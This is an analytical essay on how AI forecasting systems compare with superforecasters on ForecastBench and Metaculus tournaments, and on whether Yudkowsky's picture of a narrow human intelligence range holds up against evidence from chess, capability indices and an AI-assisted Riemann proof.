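In *How well can large language models predict the future* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd because many models had overtaken it. The public's forecasts were the same ones as before. Superforecasters still ranked first with a score of 0.081 (lower is better), and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

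Bastani and colleagues describe this gap in several ways. GPT-4.5's score was 25% worse than the superforecasters'. Superforecasters covered 68% of the distance from always saying 50% to perfect foresight, and GPT-4.5 covered 60%. The gap was also smaller than the 0.03 improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Readers who see only "25% worse" will probably think the humans are further ahead than readers who see only "8 percentage points less".

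When the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, posted these results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that they compared a single model with the median of a crowd. By the formula above, if superforecasters' predictions for a question typically lie 10 percentage points from their average, combining them lowers the Brier score by 0.01, which is half of the gap. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. That would show whether a model is as skilled as an expert, but someone choosing between a panel of experts and a single chatbot would still want the original comparison.

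In March 2026 the benchmark's scale changed. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, replaced the Brier score on the leaderboard with the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On this scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters' Brier score, by then 0.086, became 70.6, and the best models' 0.103 became 67.9. The ranking stayed the same, but the catch-up date projected from a straight trend line moved from March to May 2027, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. Kučinskas and colleagues had to withdraw a claim that the new index rewards honest forecasts as strictly as the Brier score does. On a single question, the index depends on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% would get the best expected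 score by saying 100%.

The models likely caught up sooner than the trend line predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Using several models weakens the objection about comparing one model with many people, although combining models improves accuracy less when they share errors.

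The institute tested the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, and got a p-value of 0.41. If they were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one Google DeepMind entry. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first time the institute had reported this for any AI system.

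A high p-value means that the data can't distinguish between two forecasters, which is weaker than showing that they are equally good. With only ten questions, almost any competent system would be "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The institute was careful to write that parity was "likely", that the ranges of uncertainty overlapped substantially, and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

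### People from 2024 against systems from 2026

The institute also warned that its comparison grows less reliable with time, because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. *Not So Fast*, which Good Judgment published eight days after the claim of parity, makes this its main objection. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to companies and governments, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI, but readers can check its points against the benchmark's documents.

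The age of the forecasts matters because GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the benchmark estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores. In 2024, superforecasters and Claude answered the same questions. The gap of 0.026 between them was highly significant because a question with an unexpected outcome worsened both scores.

For dataset questions, the estimate relies on models that link one period to another. Suppose a model was 0.03 worse than superforecasters on questions from 2024, and a newer system beats that model by 0.03 on questions from 2025. The newer system then looks level with the superforecasters, but this assumes that the linking model was equally good in both years. Its forecasts could get worse as its knowledge ages, which would make newer systems look better than they are. The benchmark reduces this problem by dropping models from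 the estimate once their training data is more than a year old. For market questions, the estimate uses the market price as the link, which assumes that prices were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that developers now know the templates and data sources for dataset questions and can prepare for them, while the superforecasters saw the questions for the first time. Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters did not work in teams and that each question had about eight of them, while even a basic client commission gets at least 16. The objection about teams is only partly right. Karger and colleagues report that about halfway through the nine days, the superforecasters could see each other's predictions and reasons and discuss every question. They still had less time and less structure than Good Judgment would give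 them.

The baseline thus fairly represents what 39 skilled people could do in nine days in 2024. It is a weaker guide to the best people can do in 2026, partly because they now have AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, cites an experiment with 991 people in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Someone deciding whether to replace human forecasters would want to compare AI systems with people who have such help, but for measuring AI progress, people without it might be preferable, since otherwise the baseline improves along with the systems being tested.

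AI systems also have more chances to beat the superforecasters by luck, because developers can submit new systems every two weeks, while the superforecasters had one attempt. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster predicting that with enough attempts "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If 100 weaker systems each had an independent 2% chance of ranking above the superforecasters through luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. The real chance with 100 entries would be lower, because they answer the same questions and often use the same underlying models.

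Luck does seem to have affected early rankings. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions, but by mid-April three of them had fallen below. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, which is harder to attribute to luck. Luck is still a good reason to doubt that the top entry is truly ahead of the superforecasters, but a weaker reason to doubt that the best systems are close to them.

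### The market price as a baseline

Good Judgment's most serious objection is about the copying of market prices. On market questions, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Bastani and colleagues had reported this themselves and called it a shortcut. A model that copies an accurate price will score well without doing any forecasting, so its score should be compared with the score the price itself would get.

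In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer on a forecasting forum, used the benchmark's public code and data to compare 527 entries with the market price. Each entry had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better.

The correction matters because an entry exactly as good as the market would appear to beat it 2.5% of the time in an uncorrected test. Two entries passed that test: Cassi's system, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters' median, with 0.017. Dominus points out that 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and that about two of them would look better by luck alone. The correction requires the strongest of 527 entries to have a p-value below about 0.0001. Even if only the 90 counted, the limit would be about 0.0006,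 and Cassi's p-value would still be too high.

Dominus nevertheless thinks it fair to look at both uncorrected results, because other people had singled out these two forecasters before the analysis. That argument is good for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human baseline since 2024, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for its high score on much of the same data. The superforecasters' result, however, rests on only 57 resolved questions, on which their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

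Dominus describes the 442 entries as having lost to the price they were shown, but the test used a newer price. Prompts contain the price from ten days before the forecasts are due, while the benchmark measures difficulty with the price on the due date. The newer price is more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would therefore tend to lose this test, and some of the 442 may have matched or even beaten the older price.

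Another of Dominus's calculations separates the two prices. For each market question, the benchmark subtracts the Brier score of the due-date price from the forecaster's. It averages these differences, adds back the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions (0.0769 in August 2026), and converts the result to the Brier Index. Someone who copied the due-date price would have an average difference of 0 and score 72.26. Copying the older price costs 0.0076 in accuracy and gives

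(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 = 70.93

The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, both about five points better than copying a price. Most of the leaderboard's entries, 204 of 273, scored no better than copying the price in the prompt, and 239 scored no better than copying the newer price. These counts don't account for luck.

The effect of the market price is clearest in the benchmark's own test models, which answer the same questions with and without it. Their typical score was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher still. People had the price too, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Dominus also stresses that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since good forecasts should often be close to good market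 prices.

### Level with superforecasters but not ahead of the market

The institute found parity between Cassi's system and the superforecasters, while Dominus did not find anyone who beat the market. Both findings can be true because the institute compared the two forecasters with each other and Dominus compared them with the market price. Two people who always copied the price would score the same as each other and never beat the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were both ahead of the price by similar amounts, about 0.022 and 0.017 respectively, but neither lead was large enough to rule out luck once all the entries were counted.

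Some evidence favours the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares their predictions on the day before the US election with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. Across 16 races, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. These scores assume that the Democrat won the undecided Alaska race, and the superforecasters' lead would be larger if the Republican won. But the company scored its own forecasters, and a national swing affects every race, so the 16 results provide much less evidence than 16 independent ones would.

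Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based figures. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The market baseline is meant to detect this kind of judgement, but a handful of decisions by one central bank can't show that superforecasters have it in general.

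A single entry's edge over the price is hard to measure. *Beyond Brier* (2026), a preprint that uses 25 rounds of the benchmark, estimates what each forecast adds to the price, then repeats the estimate on random halves of the questions. The resulting ranking had a reliability of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for a ranking by Brier score.

The market price is the right baseline for someone who can look it up, because a forecast that only matches it is worth nothing to them. But many decisions have no market. A system that forecasts as well as superforecasters without a price would be very useful to a company wondering whether a supplier will go bankrupt, for example. The more relevant scores for that company are those of models that had no price in their prompts and those on the dataset questions, which have no market price.

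### How a fixed forecast lost 4.7 points

In April 2026, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the best AI entry on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score was 75.6 and Cassi's AI system had 76.6. Most of this change came from the fall in the superforecasters' score. They had made no new forecasts since April, so the fall does not show that they had become worse at forecasting.

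Dominus traced the fall to the market's average Brier score, which the benchmark adds back after adjusting for difficulty. As more questions resolved, that average rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 because the new questions had been harder to predict. The superforecasters' own part of the calculation stayed at −0.0173, so their index fell from (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)) × 100, or 80.3, to (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100, or 75.6.

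The same change lowered everyone's score, so it doesn't affect rankings on any one day, but scores from different days can't be compared. The table's last column converts the April scores to the August scale by using August's average for both dates.

| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 | April result on August's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Best AI entry | 75.8 | 76.6 | 71.8 |
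| Copying the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 | 72.3 |

On a constant scale, the human score did not change, while the best AI score rose by almost five points, from slightly below the due-date price to well above it. A trend chart of the published scores would instead show a falling human line and an almost flat AI line. It would correctly show AI overtaking people, but would wrongly suggest that this happened because people got worse rather than because AI improved.

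Mixing scores from different dates is worse. A chart comparing August's AI score with April's human score of 80.3 would show people still comfortably ahead, while one comparing April's AI score with August's human score of 75.6 would show AI already ahead in the spring. Dominus recommends that the leaderboard show the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price, and that each forecaster's result be reported as a lead over the market, which doesn't change when other questions resolve.

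The comparison could still be biased if the market happened to be easy to beat on the superforecasters' questions. Forecasters in general do best against the market when its price is near 50%, and half of all market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Dominus reweighted the questions to account for this, and the superforecasters' average lead changed only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

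### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids most of these problems by inviting its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, to answer the same new questions as AI systems every season. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 99 shared questions from early 2026. Ten Pros had three days for each question. The AI systems, or bots, answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using separate questions, so luck on the shared ones could not get a bot onto the team. It then combined the forecasts within each team.

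For yes-or-no questions, the score compares the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots' average was −20.0, which means they gave the true outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. In spring 2026 it was −1.25, or about 99% as much, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In the newest results, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the Pros were ahead by just 0.26 points (p = 0.935).

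On these figures, the two teams are about level. Individually, however, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four of them did in the summer. Combining forecasts evidently helped the bots more than the Pros. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

One likely reason is that the Pros could read each other's forecasts and discuss the questions, so each Pro's forecast already contained some of the group's knowledge and there was less to gain from averaging. The individual ranking is therefore a poor measure of how well one person forecasts alone, just as the ForecastBench ranking is a poor measure of one superforecaster. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because, with many individuals, some will be ranked wrongly by luck.

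The choice of bots matters as much as the choice of people. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots from the summer scored −12.1 against the same Pros. It is fair to say that the ten best bots combined forecast as well as the best humans, but not that bots in general do.

A bot's ranking in a forecasting tournament can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. In the Metaculus Cup of spring 2026, a simple bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But as *AI forecasting in 2026* notes, it also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. The larger group includes many people who made only a few forecasts, so the second ranking better shows how the bot compares with committed forecasters.

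Stronger bots have since done better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in late August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models still couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, so both sides of this dispute include people with commercial interests.

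In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The tests on shared questions support the claim that the best systems equal top humans, within a margin that has become small, but not yet the claim that they beat them. The Pro team was still slightly ahead in the summer, and the ForecastBench result fits parity better than an AI lead.

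The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, but no results appear to have been published by early December. In the new round, people and current AI systems would again answer the same questions, so researchers would no longer need to link human results from 2024 to AI results from 2026. Good Judgment expects the round to "merely reset the clock" if the design stays the same. It would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

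## How wide is the human range on a scale of possible minds?

AI forecasting systems went from well behind the best human forecasters to roughly level with them in about two years. Whether that was fast depends on how large the gap in ability is between ordinary people and the best. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, argued that this gap is tiny on any scale that includes other possible minds, and many readers concluded that AI would cross it almost overnight. In 2025 he conceded that he had underestimated the gap. He still thinks that minds far more capable than the cleverest people are possible, and the concession doesn't affect that claim.

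### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* presents two scales of intelligence. The first shows how intelligence looks in everyday life, with a "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. The second starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, and puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, still near the left. It then continues right, towards imaginary minds such as a "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet.

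Yudkowsky put the two men together because their brains have the same parts and differ only in minor genetic adjustments. He gives an evolutionary argument for this in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006). If an adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only one person in 1,024 has all ten. Natural selection can therefore build complex machinery only from genes that nearly everyone already has, so people must share one basic design.

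Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be far off to the right. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, where the essay first appeared, noted that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Judging by shared parts would put the mouse next to Einstein too, so shared parts can't explain why the chimpanzee is so far from the village idiot.

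An archived encyclopedia article, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, quotes his conclusion from the drawing that an AI system might make "an apparently sharp jump in intelligence" because people mistake the village idiot and Einstein for the two ends of the scale. On this view, AI could seem to leap while improving at a steady rate. Scott Alexander illustrated the idea with dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 post on the blog Slate Star Codex. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

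### Four claims in one drawing

The drawing has no units, and readers can take at least four claims from it: that minds far more capable than any person's are possible, that human brains differ little from one another, that turning a dull AI into a brilliant one takes little extra engineering, and that this change takes little time.

None of these claims implies the next. The possibility of minds smarter than Einstein doesn't show how wide the human range is, since any range looks short on a long enough scale. Similar brains can also perform differently. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* makes this point with runners, whose bodies have nearly identical designs. The fastest cover 100 metres in half the time of a mediocre runner, and a mile in a quarter of the time. The same amount of engineering can take forty years or four, depending on how many people work on it and how fast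 their computers improve.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also collected evidence that people's mental performance varies widely. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study of laboratories found that the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. These people had already chosen mathematics or science, so the whole population presumably varies more. But some of the variation comes from training and effort, and it is unclear how much reflects anything like general intelligence.

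### Forty years of chess

Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked for cases in which AI had already crossed the human range. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Grace reported that chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players. They rose from a rating of 1300, which a casual club player might have, to the world champion's level of about 2800. (Grace's chart of this is partly a forecast. Its source seems to date from before 1993, so the last stretch of the line was a guess, though a good one.)

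Other games took decades as well. A draughts program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but no program beat a player of the very highest rank until 1994. Backgammon took about 20 years. Programs for Go, a board game much harder for computers than chess, needed about 25 years to cover most of the human range.

How quickly programs crossed the human range in Go also depends on where that range starts. Alexander had once used Go to support Yudkowsky. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and by March 2016 one had beaten the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Programs took about six months to go from the level of the weakest professional to that of the strongest, but decades to get there from the level of a beginner.

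Board games may have an unusually wide human range, because people choose to compete at games, such as chess, that separate strong players from weak ones. The range is much narrower for tasks that nearly all healthy adults do well, such as recognising a cat, and AI might cross it quickly. Grace acknowledged that AI crossed the human range in only years in some cases, but described these as mostly narrow or easy tasks such as arithmetic.

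### What an Elo rating measures

Chess ratings use a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91, which is ten times the opponent's 0.09. Every further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten.

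An argument about chess on an internet forum shows how much the choice of scale matters. One participant said that the gap between Magnus Carlsen, long the world's best player, and a median player was 10 to 1,000 times the gap between a median player and a hopeless one. Another replied that the first gap was less than twice the second. They agreed on the ratings, which were roughly 0 for the hopeless player, 1000 for the median player and 2850 for Carlsen. The table adds Stockfish, a chess program that one estimate puts at about 3620.

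| Gap | Elo points | Ratio of expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeless player to median player | 1,000 | 316 to 1 |
| Median player to Carlsen | 1,850 | 42,170 to 1 |
| Carlsen to Stockfish | 770 | 84 to 1 |

Carlsen's lead over the median player is 1.85 times the median player's lead over the hopeless player when measured in points, but 133 times when measured in ratios (42,170 / 316). The program's lead over Carlsen is 42% of Carlsen's lead over the median player in points, but only 0.2% in ratios.

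Points suit a drawing like Yudkowsky's better than ratios do, because gaps laid end to end on a line should add up, as points do, whereas ratios multiply. The ratio scale would also make Carlsen's lead over the median player 133 times the median player's lead over the hopeless one, even though two of the smaller leads, stacked above the median player, would reach past Carlsen.

Measured in Elo points, people span nearly four-fifths of the distance from the hopeless player to Stockfish. That looks much more like Hofstadter's picture than Yudkowsky's, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Elo is based on results between players, so it can't rate a mouse or a chimpanzee, and Yudkowsky's claim was largely about how far below people those animals are. The game also limits the top of the scale. Two players who never made a mistake would always get the same result against each other, and so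 have equal ratings, even if one could do much more outside chess.

The individual numbers are also uncertain. Stockfish's rating comes mainly from games against other programs, and nobody has carefully matched that scale to human tournament ratings. If the two scales do match, Carlsen would get about one draw in 43 games and lose the rest. The median of 1000 is a guess about people who play chess, and it would be lower if it included everyone who has never learned the rules.

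Elo also doesn't measure effort or time. The programs climbed 1,500 points in forty years, an average of 37.5 points a year. According to Grace, chess programs gain 30 to 60 points each time their hardware doubles in power. Hardware that doubled every 10 to 19 months would therefore have produced the whole climb without any improvement in the programs. The forty years may reflect the speed of progress in computer chips as much as the width of human ability.

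Grace also considered whether more humanlike systems would improve faster. From the weak correlation between people's brain size and intelligence, Grace estimated very roughly that a brain twice the size would play chess about 300 points better. An AI that gained as much from each doubling would cover the same 1,500 points in five doublings, compared with 25 to 50 for a chess program. Grace called the correlations behind this estimate problematic, and the estimate extrapolates far beyond any real difference in size between human brains.

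### A scale with mice on it

Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data convincing and tried several ways to reconcile them. AI Impacts had suggested that people differ because each generation carries new harmful mutations. Removing a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to build or that adding a part would improve it. The gap between a dull person and a brilliant one might therefore be a poor guide to how hard it is to improve an AI. Alexander accepted that mutations could explain why people vary, but not why the variation looks so large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

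Another possibility was that human brains are poorly suited to chess. Alexander imagined a child whose powerful computer can run only the building game Minecraft, so the child makes a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Weak chess players might waste their brains' power in a similar way, while strong players use more of it. But self-driving cars in 2017 also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers, even though driving draws on abilities that evolution built into the brain.

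Alexander also wondered whether AI seems to linger in the human range because it is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. "Human level" would then be an average of superhuman and subhuman skills. He thought this was partly true, but was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often. A commenter offered a good explanation: people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance of winning.

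Alexander thought the best explanation was that Yudkowsky's drawing is wrong and the human range is immense. On an invented "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and kept gaining four points a year would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's, and would spend most of that time within the human range.

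We can't use real measurements to choose between the two drawings, because the answer depends on whether the scale shows ratios or differences. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times compared with three), but the step from chimpanzee to person is larger as a difference (5 units compared with 2).

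Alexander also compared brain volumes, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men. He thought this range was about as wide as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. The figures don't quite support this. Chimpanzee brains are 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, so the gap is 550 to 775, while the men's range is only 450. But a sample of 46 men from one population understates how much people vary, and brain volume is a poor guide to ability.

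If the human range is wide, steady progress would take a long time to cross it, which should reassure anyone worried about a sudden jump. But Alexander also saw a reason for concern. Evolution produced people from apelike ancestors quickly by its own standards. If that step was as large as his scale suggests, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

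### How long is a small amount of time?

In 2025 an X user wrote that recent years had shown the "tiny gap" chart to be "completely wrong". Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but that he had won a clear bet against colleagues who took the other side. He wrote that the distance so far was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both OpenAI models from 2024.

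Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years. That is short compared with the whole history of the field, and chess programs took about eight times as long to cross most of their human range. Critics instead compared it with what people had said at the time. Yudkowsky had once defined a "fast" rise in AI capability as one that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Alexander had described the same scenario with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. Five years is about sixty times as long as the month in Alexander's example.

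The critics' baseline is fairer for judging the forecast, because plans depend on it. A government can pass a law in five years but not in a month. Yudkowsky's percentage is more useful as a reply to someone who expected AI to spend as long within the human range of ability as it had spent below it.

Participants disagreed partly about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some pointed out that the 2008 essay is mainly about how much room there is above Einstein, which the speed of recent models' improvement doesn't test. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the time it takes to go from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. The older talk of weeks and hours is harder to judge because it concerned an AI that improves itself, while people did most of the work of improving the models of the early 2020s.

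Others attributed the slow climb to the training method. They argued that imitating human text takes language models quickly to the level of typical writing, but that further progress is slower because text by brilliant people is scarce. A different kind of AI might therefore still cross the range in a few weeks. Critics objected that measured performance had kept rising at about the same rate or faster, with no slowdown at the point where the gains from imitation should have run out. The argument also makes the drawing almost impossible to disprove unless its defenders say in advance which systems would count as a test.

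### Average people, experts and top performers on one scale

None of these estimates measured people and AI on the same general scale. In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to do so in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. The lab entered groups of people into the data as if each were a model. It then fitted a straight line to the leading models' scores over time and noted when the line crossed each group's score.

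| Group | Score | When the AI trend crosses it | Human results used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 | Online workers on two tests |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 | Four results, one from a single student |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | Three results, one of them an estimate |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | No date given | Two results |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) | Two results |

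Crossing the whole range, from average person to top performer, would take four years and ten months, close to the time in Yudkowsky's reply. Experts are at the midpoint of this range.

These positions rest on very little evidence. The top performer's score comes from the best player of a geography game, who got 90%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who also got 90% on a set of hard competition problems. The skilled generalist's position is based partly on one computer science student, who scored 40% on the same problems. One of the two scores for the committee of experts is not a test result but the rate at which finance experts agreed with one another.

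The lab's 95% range for the last crossing, May 2027 to March 2028, leaves out uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale. AI gains about 0.8 points a year on the fitted line, so an error of half a point in the top performers' score would move the date by about seven months, further than the published range extends in either direction.

The order of the groups also depends on which tests are included. The lab removed 8 of its 38 benchmarks, such as puzzles about everyday situations, because people find them easy and AI models have done poorly on them. With those eight included, the average person ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. The method rates tests as harder when AI models do worse on them, so ordinary people got a great deal of credit for common sense. Experts had rarely taken the common-sense tests, so they got no credit for them.

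The lab filled in some of the missing results by assuming that experts would get full marks wherever average people scored above 90%. Most expert groups then moved back above the average person, so the strange order came partly from gaps in the data. But leaving out the eight benchmarks also removes most of the tests on which people do better than AI, which makes the date when AI passed the average person look earlier and more definite than it was.

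A later version of the analysis, from August 2026, kept the common-sense tests and gave every model and group four scores instead of one. AI had probably passed all the human groups in scientific knowledge and reasoning. It was reaching the level of the skilled generalist in long computer tasks. It had probably passed the average person on abstract puzzles, but the trend would not reach top performers until mid-2028. Four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human groups differently, in some cases shifting the dates by years. On this evidence, AI doesn't cross the human range on a single date, because the ranking of people and models differs between skills.

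### The Riemann hypothesis and the projection for 2027

In early 2026 the lab could still write that "elite individual performance remains out of reach for now". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It limits how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a simple estimate.

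Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. They had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs had checked the proof.

Claude and Alpöge together did better than every mathematician who had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the previous 167 years, but the result alone doesn't show how much of that to credit to AI. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A fair human baseline is what an expert of Alpöge's standing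 could do without Claude, and the history of the problem suggests that this is much less.

Other results involved less human help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of guidance with the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI had also released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

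These results don't strictly contradict the lab's date of October 2027, because the lab was projecting an average over many tests. They do show that its top human score is a poor measure of the best that people can achieve. The lab gives Fields Medal mathematicians as an example of top performers, but its only mathematical result at that level is the Olympiad medallist's 90% on competition problems. Those problems have known answers, and solving them quickly is a different task from answering a question that no one has been able to answer.

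In mathematics, AI crossed the human range in roughly the time Yudkowsky's reply implies. The Riemann proof came just under four years after the lab's date for AI reaching the level of the average person, and two to two and a half years after GPT-4o or o1, Yudkowsky's own candidates for the village idiot. This was far faster than in chess, and it counts against the expectation that AI would spend decades within the human range in every field. It was also far slower than in Alexander's January, which ended with the same theorem.

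### A dot in the space of possible minds

Yudkowsky's second well-known picture is a map of possible minds, from another 2008 essay, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. It shows all of humanity as a tiny dot inside a larger region of minds that people could still recognise as persons, with an enormous space of other minds beyond that region. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. The idea of mapping minds is older, and *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) credits a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman.

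Yudkowsky's main conclusion was that if there are 2 to the power of a trillion possible minds of a certain size, a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* draws the practical lesson that the answer to most questions about what AI will do depends on its design.

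Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, called this map of possible minds extremely misleading. A mind has very many features, so the map should have many dimensions, and real data in such spaces usually fill only thin, tangled strands. Pope argued that the minds people can build occupy a small part of the map. Few learning methods work well, and those that do, like the brain's, mostly predict what comes next and learn a little from reward. Developers also train nearly all powerful models on human text, which makes the models more like people.

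The size of the dot is a bad measure of similarity. Suppose that minds vary along 1,000 independent dimensions and that people cover 90% of the possible range on each one. People would still fill only 0.9^1000 of the space, a fraction with 45 zeros after the decimal point. With 40 dimensions, the share would be 1.5%. Almost any group looks like a dot when the map has enough dimensions, even a group that varies widely on every one of them.

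But Pope's strands don't show that AI is close to people. One reply on the forum was that the two pictures are compatible. If minds that work vary in 40 important ways and people differ in only three, humanity still occupies a small corner. Pope cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image-recognition network by adjusting only 40 numbers, though it had nearly 30 million. This suggests that networks with similar training end up much alike, but not that they end up like us. The image networks that made the same mistakes as each other are a clear counterexample, because they hardly ever made the same ones as people.

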